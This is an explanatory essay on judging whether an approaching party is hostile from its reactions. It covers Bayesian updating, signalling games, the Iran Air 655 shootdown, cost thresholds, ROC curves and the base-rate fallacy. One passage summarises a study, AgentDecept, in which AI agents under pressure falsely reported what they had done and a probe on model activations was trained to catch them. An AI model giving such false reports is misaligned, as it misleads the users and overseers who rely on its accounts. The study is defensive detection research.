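# Inferring whether an approaching party is hostile from its reactions, and how deception degrades the inference

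## An approaching party whose intent is hidden

Inferring intent from reactions is a problem in game theory, robotics and security. An observer meets another party that may be harmless or hostile, and must judge its intent from its behaviour alone. The observer can wait and watch, or it can act and see how the other party reacts, which often reveals more. Either way, a hostile party that knows it is being watched has a reason to behave as a harmless one would. Economists study the same problem in hiring and insurance, and network defenders face it whenever a user of uncertain loyalty asks for more access.

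### The checkpoint game

Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the problem small enough to work through by hand. A party approaches a checkpoint from 12 units away. The guard, an autonomous agent, has ten rounds to work out whether the party is an ordinary traveller or an attacker. In each round, the guard first picks a probing action to see how the party reacts, which can be a hand signal, a loudspeaker or a flare. The party then stays where it is or moves one unit closer. A probe can't push the party back or hold it in place, so it matters only for the reaction it draws. The guard's only task is to identify the party, which ends 2 units short of the checkpoint even if it advances in every round.

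| Probing action | Benign party stays | Benign party proceeds | Penalty if the party is benign | Penalty if the party is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loudspeaker | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Flare | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0 |

A benign party reacts only to the latest probe. On average, it advances 4 units over ten hand signals but only 1 over ten flares. The flare gets the most obedience but also does the most harm. Before discounting, which makes later rounds count for less, the guard is penalised 7.0 for aiming ten flares at a harmless traveller and 1.0 for ten hand signals. The other part of the guard's payoff improves as it becomes more certain that the party is hostile or that it is benign, so the guard weighs what it learns from a probe against the harm done to innocent people.

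The attacker wants to get close quickly. Its reward in a round is 1.1 raised to the number of units gained, minus 1, which is 0 at the starting line, 0.1 after one unit and about 1.59 after ten. Shen and How generate its behaviour from a model that balances progress against resemblance to a benign party. Because they vary that balance and give no table of the attacker's reactions, anyone working an example by hand has to assume a figure for them.

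The approaching party is one of two types, benign or hostile. A type is the private fact that determines what a player wants. The prior is the probability of the hostile type before the observer has seen any reaction. The belief is the observer's current probability of that type, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule after each reaction.

To act on its belief, the observer needs a threshold above which it treats the party as hostile. Two rates describe how well it does. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of hostile parties that it treats as hostile. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign parties that it treats as hostile. Suppose 50 attackers and 950 travellers come up the road, and the guard flags 40 of the attackers and 95 of the travellers. The guard's detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%.

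Shen and How use "true positive rate" to mean the average belief, at the end of the game, that a hostile party is hostile, rather than the share of hostile parties detected. The two measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, one guard ends every encounter with an attacker at a belief of 0.8, while another ends four in five at 1 and the fifth at 0. Both average 0.8, but with a threshold of 0.9, the first guard detects no attackers and the second detects 80%.

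### Letting chance draw the type

What the guard should do depends on what it thinks the party wants. The party's reaction depends on what it thinks the guard thinks, and the guard should allow for that too, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this infinite regress for the slow progress of the theory up to then, and proposed a way round it. He replaced the original game with one that begins with a lottery to draw the party's type. The party learns the result and the guard does not, but both know the odds. This turns the guard's ignorance of the rules of the game into ignorance of one earlier move, which game theory already had methods to handle.

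At the checkpoint, chance draws "hostile" with a probability equal to the prior. Shen and How train their guard this way, starting each simulated encounter with a random draw of the type. Harsanyi also offered a more concrete reading, in which chance picks the player from a population of mixed types. The guard's prior is then its estimate of the share of attackers among the people who use this road.

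The device works only if the two players' probabilities are consistent with a single lottery. They are not if a guard expects one traveller in a hundred to be hostile while the attacker is certain that the guard expects one in three. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a variant that handles such cases. It treats every type as a separate player, who fixes a plan before the lottery decides which of them takes part. For example, the traveller and the attacker each decide what they would do after a hand signal or a flare before the lottery selects one of them to approach the guard.

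Selten's picture is useful even when the probabilities are consistent. The guard faces only one party, but can't interpret its reaction without some idea of how the other type would have reacted in the same situation. The observer's assumption about how each type reacts in each situation is called the opponent model.

The types must also have the same actions available to them. Shen and How assume this explicitly, because an action that only one type could take would identify that type as soon as it occurred. If attackers could run and travellers could not, any running figure would have to be an attacker. This restriction is mild. Harsanyi showed that a model can always treat a missing action as an available one with a payoff so low that the player never chooses it, which turns differences in ability into differences in preferences.

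*Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) models a network in which a legitimate user and an attacker can both request higher privileges, and the request looks the same from either. Granting it to the legitimate user benefits both the user and the defender, while granting it to the attacker benefits the attacker and harms the defender. The paper also describes how a defender can regain something close to a telltale action by setting up a honeypot, a decoy machine that holds nothing of value and that no legitimate user has reason to use. Activity there reveals the attacker, provided the attacker cannot tell the decoy from a real machine.

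### Signalling, screening and probing

Games with a hidden type differ in who moves first. In signalling games, the informed party does. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, use the example of a used-car sale. The owner knows whether the car is good or bad and offers a warranty of zero to four months. The buyer sees the offer and responds, and the game ends. A long warranty costs the owner of a bad car more in repairs than the owner of a good one, so the buyer can infer something about the car from the offer.

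In screening, the uninformed party moves first by setting terms and letting the other party choose among them. Used-car buyers would be screening if they published a menu of warranties and prices and waited to see which combination the owner chose. A checkpoint would be screening travellers if it offered a quick lane with a search and a slow lane without one. The guard could then sort travellers by the lane they chose, without asking them further questions.

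In probing, the uninformed party acts, watches the reaction and uses it to choose its next action. Shen and How call this active perception, while others call it active goal recognition. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) credits the active goal recognition problem to Amato and Baisero, who in 2019 described an observer that has to recognise another agent's goal while completing its own task.

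*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) explains why probing can work better than passive watching. Someone mixing batter might be making pancakes or muffins, and a robot that only watches learns little until the two recipes diverge. The paper's robot plans its moves to steer the person towards "critical decision points", states in which people with different goals would do different things next. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. However, it relies on an assumed model of how people pursue each goal, so someone who deliberately departed from that model at a decision point could mislead it.

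Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, model that possibility. An employer has a worker on probation and decides at every moment whether to hire, fire or keep testing, and what sort of test to run. A bad worker can, with effort, perform like a good one. In most earlier models, they point out, either the learner chose among sources of evidence that did not react to being consulted, or the informed party manipulated a test whose design never changed. When the employer can change the test and the worker can manipulate it, a more searching test gives the bad worker more reason to imitate a good one. The employer also cannot commit to a schedule of future tests.

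The checkpoint mixes signalling and probing in much the same way. The guard probes by choosing a question, which it may change in the next round. The approaching party signals through its answer, since it knows its own type and may care how the guard reads it. Staying put works like the warranty, because an attacker that does so gives up a unit of progress it wanted. Unlike the employer, the guard cannot stop early and plays all ten rounds however sure it becomes.

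### Equilibrium, pooling and separating

The meaning of a reaction depends on how each type behaves, and a strategic party's behavior depends on how it expects the observer to interpret it. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the strategies and beliefs are consistent with each other. The equilibrium specifies a strategy for the observer, a strategy for each type, and the observer's belief after every possible reaction. Given the beliefs, each strategy must be a best reply to the others at every stage of the game. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule after any reaction that has a positive probability under those strategies.

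Kreps and Sobel sort equilibria by how much the informed party's behaviour reveals. If both types at the checkpoint can choose freely how to react to a flare, their behaviour can follow three patterns. In pooling, both types stay, and the guard's belief remains at the prior. In separating, the traveller stays and the attacker proceeds, so the guard can identify either type from one reaction. In partial separation, the traveller might always stay while the attacker stays half the time. Proceeding then exposes the attacker, while staying lowers the guard's suspicion without removing it. Whether any of these patterns is an equilibrium depends on the consequences of each reaction. An attacker who would suffer badly from being recognised will not keep proceeding while every traveller stays.

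If both types pool by always staying after a flare, Bayes' rule does not determine what the guard should believe about a party that steps forward, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief in that case. Kreps and Sobel show that the observer can then assume the worst of anyone who does something unexpected, and so deter everyone from doing it. A guard who takes any step forward as proof of hostility may find that nobody steps forward, and so never learn whether the suspicion was right.

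Game theorists have tried to narrow down these beliefs. Under the intuitive criterion, for example, the observer rules out any type that would lose by making the unexpected move, however the observer responded. Critics object that this loss is measured against the payoffs of the same equilibrium the criterion is used to test.

Pooling also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Stiglitz and Kosenko (2024), in *The Economics of Information in a World of Disinformation*, quote the game theorist Robert Aumann as saying that in the long run, "you cannot use information without revealing it". They add that this fails with more than two decision makers, but the checkpoint has only two. An attacker that matches the benign frequencies exactly reveals nothing, but against ten hand signals it gains an average of 4 units instead of the 10 it would have gained by advancing openly.

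Shen and How do not solve their game for an equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy protects against a perfect opponent. They expected a guard with a reasonable opponent model to do better against the imperfect opponents it is likely to meet. Their benign party, a traveller, reacts to each probe with fixed probabilities rather than strategically. Those probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every reaction an attacker can give is one a traveller sometimes gives too. Full separation therefore cannot happen in the game as published, and the guard can become nearly but never entirely sure that it is facing an attacker. A traveller walks on through ten hand signals about once in 9,500 encounters, and through ten flares once in ten billion.

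## Updating belief from reactions

The guard uses Bayes' rule to work out how far each reaction should move its belief. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the party is hostile divided by the probability that it is benign. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

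The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed reaction from a hostile party divided by its probability from a benign one. A ratio above 1 raises the guard's suspicion, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a belief.

The odds form comes from writing Bayes' rule once for each type and dividing one result by the other. The overall probability of the reaction appears in both and cancels, so all the guard needs to know about the reaction is how many times more likely one type is to show it than the other.

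### One flare, then another

Shen and How's figures for the benign party give one of the two probabilities in each ratio. For the other, suppose that an attacker who makes no effort at disguise proceeds with probability 0.9 after any probe and stays with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the prior is 10%.

| Probing action | Odds multiplier if the party proceeds | Belief afterwards | Odds multiplier if the party stays | Belief afterwards |
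|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | 2.25 | 20% | 1/6 | 1.8% |
| Loudspeaker | 3.6 | 29% | 1/7.5 | 1.5% |
| Flare | 9 | 50% | 1/9 | 1.2% |

A party that walks on through one flare is equally likely to be an attacker or a harmless traveller. Of 1,000 parties, 100 are attackers and 900 are travellers. Nine in ten attackers walk on through a flare, but only one in ten travellers do, so 90 of each walk on after the first. After a second flare, 81 attackers and 9 travellers are still walking, which raises the belief that such a party is hostile to 90%. Walking on through a third raises it to 98.8%.

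After the first flare, 10 attackers and 810 travellers stay. Staying looks like strong evidence of innocence here, but only because we assume attackers rarely stay. If attackers imitated travellers perfectly, every multiplier in the table would be 1.

Reactions can cancel out, and their order doesn't affect the result. With flares, each stay undoes exactly one advance, so a party that defies two flares and obeys a third is back at 50%. With hand signals, one stay undoes more than two advances, because it divides the odds by 6, while two advances multiply them by only about 5.1 (2.25 × 2.25).

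### How much a reaction reveals on average

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence can be measured as a distance. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Raising a belief from 10% to 99% means multiplying the odds by 891, which is about 6.8 nats.

A defied flare adds 2.2 nats and an obeyed one subtracts 2.2. The undisguised attacker defies nine flares in ten, so the guard gains on average

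0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats per flare.

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the hostile party's behaviour from the benign party's. It is the sum, over all possible reactions, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio weighted by the probability that a hostile party gives that reaction. The divergence is zero when both types react identically and positive otherwise. If the two types differ at all, a guard with a correct opponent model therefore becomes more confident, on average, that an attacker is hostile.

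The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed the theory of testing hypotheses one observation at a time in the 1940s, approximated the number of observations needed as the total gain needed divided by the average gain per observation. The total needed here is 6.8 nats. Flares yield an average of 1.76 nats per use, so about four are needed. The loudspeaker yields 0.95 and needs about seven uses. The hand signal yields 0.55 and needs about twelve, which is more than the ten rounds the guard has.

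Wald's approximation assumes that the belief lands exactly on its target, but each flare moves it in a large jump. When the attacker has advanced three more times than it has stayed, the guard's belief is 98.8%, just short of the 99% target. A lead of four raises it to 99.9%, and reaching that lead takes exactly five flares on average. Over a full game of ten flares, the guard finishes above 99% in about 99% of its encounters with an undisguised attacker. With ten hand signals, it does so in only 35% of them, because the attacker must walk on after all ten signals for the belief to pass 99%.

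It is easier to clear a traveller than to expose an attacker, at least with the milder probes. On average, a traveller's reaction to a hand signal moves the belief 0.75 nats towards "benign", while an attacker's reaction moves it 0.55 nats towards "hostile". Lowering the probability that the party is hostile from 10% to 1% takes 2.4 nats, or about three hand signals.

Shen and How use the same divergence to measure how far their attacker's behaviour departs from a traveller's.

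### The update in general form

The checkpoint example has two types, two reactions and a guard who sees everything. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen, 2019) derives a belief update for a wider class of games, in which one side's type is hidden and the other's is common knowledge. In its test case, which resembles the checkpoint, a grasshopper officer meets a cloaked stranger who may be an allied beaver or an enemy turtle heading for its home base. The officer can watch where the stranger goes, or accept a penalty to use a probe that identifies the stranger's type correctly with probability 0.8.

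Unlike a flare, that probe has a likelihood ratio of 4 whatever the stranger does. Starting from even odds, one "enemy" result raises the belief that the stranger is an enemy to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The turtle can mislead the officer by setting off towards the beavers' base, but it can't fake a probe result.

The update has two steps. The observer first carries its old belief forward, allowing for how the physical situation may have changed and leaving the type alone. It then multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that this type would have produced what it has just observed:

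new belief in type h ∝ old belief in type h × Σ P(observation | action) × P(action | type h, situation)

The sum runs over all the actions the other party might have taken, and the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When the observer sees the action itself, only one term of the sum remains, and with two types the formula reduces to the odds form.

The sum matters when the observer's view is poor. Assume that fog makes the guard misread one reaction in five. An attacker would then appear to proceed through a flare with probability 0.74, and a traveller with probability 0.26. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.8, so seeing the party apparently defy a flare raises the guard's belief that it is hostile from 10% to 24%, instead of to 50%. If the guard misread half of all reactions, the ratio would be 1. Shen describes the same limiting case, in which observations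 carry no information about actions and the observer can learn nothing about the type.

The derivation assumes that the other party's type never changes. This is reasonable over ten rounds at a checkpoint, but less so if a traveller loses patience at the sixth flare and turns violent. Shen also assumes that everyone can see the physical situation, because the calculation is otherwise intractable. Finally, the observer must see the other party's actions well enough for them to be useful evidence.

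Shen also assumes that each party chooses its action only from its type and what it currently sees, on the grounds that the hidden party already knows the observer's type and has nothing left to infer. This excludes an attacker who tracks how suspicious the guard has become, and innocent traits that persist between rounds. For example, a deaf traveller who ignores one loudspeaker message will ignore the next, so a guard who treats the two reactions as independent evidence counts the same deafness twice.

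The most important assumption is the opponent model, because the observer needs one for every type. Shen and How's guard compares each reaction with the behaviour of an average attacker, and doesn't try to work out which sort it faces. Suppose that travellers on this road walk through flares 30% of the time, perhaps because many of them have never seen one, but the guard believes the figure is 10%. After two defied flares the guard is 90% sure that the traveller is hostile, when it should be 50% sure, even though its arithmetic is correct. Shen describes an agent in this position as having learned the best policy for its "imagined world".

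### Silence as a reaction: Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. Iran used the airfield for both military and civilian flights. The crew challenged the aircraft repeatedly by radio and got no answer. Vincennes shot it down seven minutes after take-off. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled service to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died.

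The radio challenge was a probing action and silence was the reaction. Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, listed the lack of response among his reasons for judging the aircraft hostile. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later counted it among the problems that Rogers could not discount. The weight of silence as evidence depends on how often an attacker would stay silent and how often an airliner would. An attacker would presumably stay silent often, though not always. An Iranian military patrol plane answered a challenge from Vincennes that same morning and promised to keep away. The dispute is over how often an airliner would stay silent.

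The Airbus's silence after most of the warnings is not evidence that it was hostile. UPI (1988) reported that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that investigated the loss, found that American ships sent seven challenges on a military emergency frequency, which the Airbus had no equipment to receive, and four on the civilian one, 121.5 MHz. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the numbers as five and four. An airliner is certain to be silent on a frequency it can't receive, so the likelihood ratio of that silence, for a hostile aircraft against an airliner, can't exceed 1. If anything, the silence points slightly towards an airliner, since a military aircraft might have replied.

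The investigators found reasons to expect an answer to the four warnings on the civilian frequency. ICAO (1989) noted that the crew knew of a company instruction to monitor 121.5 MHz at all times over the Gulf, and found them properly qualified, with no indication that they were unfit to fly. The United States had published a notice in September 1987 asking aircraft in the region to listen on one of the two emergency frequencies. Airliners did sometimes respond to challenges. In June a British Airways crew acknowledged one from another American warship, turned as directed, and immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

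There were also good reasons to expect silence. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American investigation, concluded that the pilot "probably was not monitoring" the civilian emergency frequency, because take-off and climb are busy and the crew had to talk to two control centres. Fogarty also found the warnings ambiguous. They addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by course and speed, so a crew that heard one might not have realised it was the one being addressed. ICAO raised the same possibility.

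Crowe called the crew's failure to monitor the radio frequency and respond negligent. That may be fair, but applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how often airline crews actually fail to answer, whatever their instructions are. The Navy had little data on this. Of the 150 challenges its ships in the region issued in the month before the shooting, only two went to airliners, while 125 went to Iranian military aircraft.

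In the table below, the whole exchange counts as one reaction, and an attacker would stay silent with probability 0.95. All the figures are assumed. The two priors represent a calm and an anxious observer.

| Chance that an airliner stays silent | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief from a 10% prior | Belief from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 68% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 17% | 66% |
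| 0.90 | 1.06 | 10.5% | 51% |

If nearly every airliner answers, silence is damning. If most don't, it is close to worthless, and the observer ends up where it started.

Repeating a call provides less evidence than it seems to. Suppose that half of the airliners climbing out of Bandar Abbas have no radio tuned to 121.5 MHz. Those crews will never answer, so the likelihood ratio of silence can't exceed 2, even if no attacker ever answers. From a prior of 10%, the probability that the aircraft is hostile can't rise above about 18%, however many times the ship calls. An officer who instead treated eleven unanswered calls as eleven independent reactions, each with a ratio of 1.9, would reach 99%. This is the same error as in the deaf traveller example. Whether the radio is on the right channel is part of the physical situation, which the ship can't see, and it stays the same from one call to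 the next.

Fogarty's "probably" suggests that at least half is a fair guess. Fogarty made that judgement afterwards, about a crew already known to be innocent and silent, but the workload behind it would affect any crew leaving that airfield. *Loss of Communication with ATC*, by the pilots' federation IFALPA, lists everyday causes of lost radio contact, such as equipment failure, a wrong channel or a volume knob turned too low. This supports the general point that silence is often innocent, but the missing number is the share of innocent aircraft that are silent, not the share of silent aircraft that are innocent.

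Fogarty recommended that warnings quote the intended aircraft's transponder code, a four-digit number that an airliner broadcasts and its crew would recognise. More innocent crews would then answer, so silence would be stronger evidence of hostility. The head of US Central Command rejected the recommendation on the grounds that the Navy had already revised the wording and it was adequate.

The prior was also disputed. Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its pleading against the United States at the International Court of Justice, used ICAO's report to argue that the ship should have expected an airliner. Sixty-six commercial flights had used the route in about a month, Vincennes had the timetable on board, and Flight 655 was the only flight scheduled to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas early that morning. The American investigators pointed out that it took off 27 minutes late. Iran had also recently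 moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, and its jets had flown from there during a battle with American ships in April.

The aircraft's silence was only one reason the ship shot it down. The crew had also identified it as an F-14, and in the last minute Rogers heard that it was descending towards the ship. Both reports were wrong. The ship's own recordings show that the aircraft climbed throughout and transmitted only a civilian code. Navy medical specialists suggested that one operator unconsciously distorted the data to fit the F-14 report after it had spread among the crew. Bayes' rule can't correct this kind of error because it takes the observation as given, so a belief that shapes what the observer sees will keep confirming itself.

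Another American warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and sent the last of the four civilian-frequency warnings. That warning also got no reply. The ship's captain judged the aircraft no threat, citing among other things the aircraft's course relative to Sides, the absence of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done.

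## False alarms, misses and when to act

The captains of Vincennes and Sides disagreed about whether Flight 655 was a threat. Two observers can also agree on the probability that a party is hostile and still be right to act differently, because a mistake would harm one of them more. To decide whether to act on that probability, an observer has to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a miss.

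### Where to set the threshold

Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, and let p be the guard's belief that the party is hostile. If the guard treats the party as hostile, the probability that it has wronged a traveller is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it lets the party through, the expected cost is p × M. Treating the party as hostile is cheaper when

(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

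The fraction on the right is the threshold. In odds, the guard should act once the odds of hostility exceed F/M.

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should act once the probability that the party is hostile exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, that threshold rises to 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. Both ratios are assumptions and don't come from Shen and How's game, where the penalties are for the probes and the guard never has to stop anyone.

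In the earlier example, the prior probability of hostility is 10% and an undisguised attacker proceeds despite a warning nine times in ten. If the party proceeds after one flare, the probability that it is hostile rises to 50%. A guard with the 0.2 threshold should then act, while a guard with the 0.67 threshold should hold off until the party defies a second flare, which raises the probability to 90%. If the party instead defies one hand signal, the probability rises to exactly 20%, and the first guard does equally well by acting or holding off.

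*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably genuine. In the paper's example, refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance and the 2% of the payment it would have earned. Approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and the bank also misses the $20 benefit of catching the fraud. The probability of fraud above which the bank should refuse is about 23% for a $50 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 one.

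F and M each measure how much worse the wrong decision about a party is than the right decision about that same party. If stopping an attacker means a gunfight, M is the harm the attacker would do if not stopped minus the harm the gunfight would do.

Someone's threshold for acting also shows, by the same formula, how they weigh a miss against a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, considers a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a guard who insists on 90% certainty before acting is implicitly treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss.

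### Trading detection against false alarms

Suppose the guard gives ten hand signals and flags any party that kept walking through at least a set number of them. Lowering that number flags more attackers but also more travellers. The table assumes the same attacker, and its last two columns are for 1,000 parties, 100 of them attackers.

| Advances needed for a flag | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attackers flagged | Travellers flagged |
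|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 74% | 0.17% | 74 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 93% | 1.2% | 93 | 11 |
| 7 | 99% | 5.5% | 99 | 49 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 17% | 100 | 150 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War, plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. The curve starts at zero on both rates, where the detector flags nobody, and ends at 100% on both, where it flags everybody. Flagging people at random gives the straight line between those ends, so a useful detector's curve has to lie above that line.

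The best point on the curve depends on the prior and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Lowering the cutoff from nine advances to eight catches 19 more attackers and flags 10 more travellers, which is worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than about twice as bad as a miss. Lowering it again to seven catches about 6 more attackers and flags 38 more travellers, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The guards with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.67 therefore both choose eight. They disagreed after one flare, but ten reactions usually move the belief close enough to 0 or 1 that the exact threshold matters less.

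One number is not enough to describe a detector's performance. Flagging everyone gives a detection rate of 100%, and overall accuracy is misleading when attackers are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) showed this for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. It assumed a polygraph accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports. At one threshold, the test catches 8 spies and flags 1,598 loyal employees. At a stricter one, it catches 2 spies and flags 39 loyal employees. The stricter test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies, and a test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. The laxer threshold flags about 260 more loyal employees for each extra spy caught.

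The usual summary of the whole curve is the area under it (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hostile party a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. With ten hand signals, the AUROC is 0.995 for every row of the table above, although detection ranges from 35% to 99.8%.

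Much of the area under the ROC curve also comes from false alarm rates at which nobody would operate. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), on systems that verify identity from biometric data, treats false match rates below 1% as the working range, so about 99% of the curve's width falls outside it. The paper recommends reporting performance at the threshold in use, with a confidence interval.

An experiment with language models shows how far the summary and the working figures can diverge. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning an online purchase, put them under pressure, and had an automated judge compare their reports with what they had done. They then replayed the agents' transcripts through a second language model and trained a classifier to recognise false reports from that model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing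 text. On runs by Gemini models, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.979.

| False alarm rate | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The 56.8% detection rate represents 21 of only 37 deceptive runs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 71%. Zhang and colleagues measured detection per run but set the false alarm rate per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors in different turns were independent, a 2% false alarm rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs of that length at least once. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) argues, in the context of network security, that detection and false alarm rates are useful for comparison only if they come from the same detector, decision rule and test data.

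### When attackers are rare

Suppose one party in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of attackers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 parties, 100 are attackers and 99,900 are harmless travellers. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are true. Expecting most of them to be true because the detector is accurate is the base-rate fallacy, which means neglecting how rare attackers are.

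Catching more attackers would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if the detector caught every attacker, that share would be only 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. The absence of an alarm is very reassuring, since only about one unflagged party in 20,000 is hostile.

When an alarm means a 9% chance that the party is hostile, acting on it immediately makes sense only if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio of the evidence has to exceed F/M multiplied by the prior odds that the party is benign, here 999 to 1, where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. A guard for whom a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm needs a ratio of about 250, and one for whom a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss needs about 2,000. The detector's alarm has a ratio of 95, which is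 too low for either guard. Three defied flares in a row have a ratio of 729, which is enough for the first guard but not for the second.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this arithmetic to the tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence if released before trial. For a "high risk" label to be right at least half the time, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 if 1% of defendants would commit violence, and about 32 if 3% would. Current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. Rescaling a tool's scores without changing the ranking of defendants can't close the gap, because the tool can still only flag the same groups of people.

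The standard treatment of the problem in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It considers a small network that logs a million records a day, and assumes two intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is suspect. With perfect detection, about 2% of alarms are true at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and two-thirds are true at a rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms are true at the lower false alarm rate.

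Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does. In the test results then available, detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to the required rate, though it was unclear whether they would do so outside the tests. The exact rate required depends on Axelsson's guesses about how often intrusions happen, but the conclusion holds wherever intrusions are rare.

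Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 leading security papers and surveyed the researchers who wrote them. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy was frequent in the field. The review found the fallacy, to some degree, in at least 17% of the papers, and more than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable for the task.

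One remedy is to check again after an alarm. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first, a second alarm would raise the belief from 9% to 90%. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one in this way. The National Research Council recommended using a failed polygraph, if at all, only to trigger an investigation, and noted that no more accurate follow-up test existed. Repeating the same test may add little, since a traveller who missed the first call because he is deaf will miss the second too.

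### What a single cost leaves out

F stands for several kinds of harm, and they don't all behave like a fixed price per false alarm.

The harm to innocent people can be extreme, as with the 290 deaths on Iran Air 655, and it can fall more heavily on some groups than others. In Florida data that Pollanen analysed, the risk tool COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend violently, against 4.9% of white ones. An average F does not show that difference. Pollanen also calculates that if 3% of defendants would commit a violent offence and a tool has a likelihood ratio of 4, courts would have to detain about nine flagged people to prevent one offence, assuming detention always prevents it.

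False alarms also cause delay. At the laxer of the two polygraph thresholds, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find 8 spies. Assuming each case took a day, that would be about seven years' work for one investigator. Meanwhile, the loyal employees wait under suspicion or lose their posts.

Some of the harm from false alarms comes later, through lost cooperation. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could lower morale and drive away people with scarce skills, but it did not measure these effects. It also cited evidence that truthful people may react to the test much as liars do if others believe they are guilty. If the same is true at a checkpoint, a traveller whom guards have wrongly stopped may react more like an attacker the next time, which would make everyone's reactions weaker evidence of hostility.

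Finally, people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson found no experiments on this among security staff, but indirect evidence from studies of operators in power stations, factories and large ships suggested that most would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. Some researchers still accept this risk. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than expected, but argues that having analysts sift through them is better than missing a real attack.

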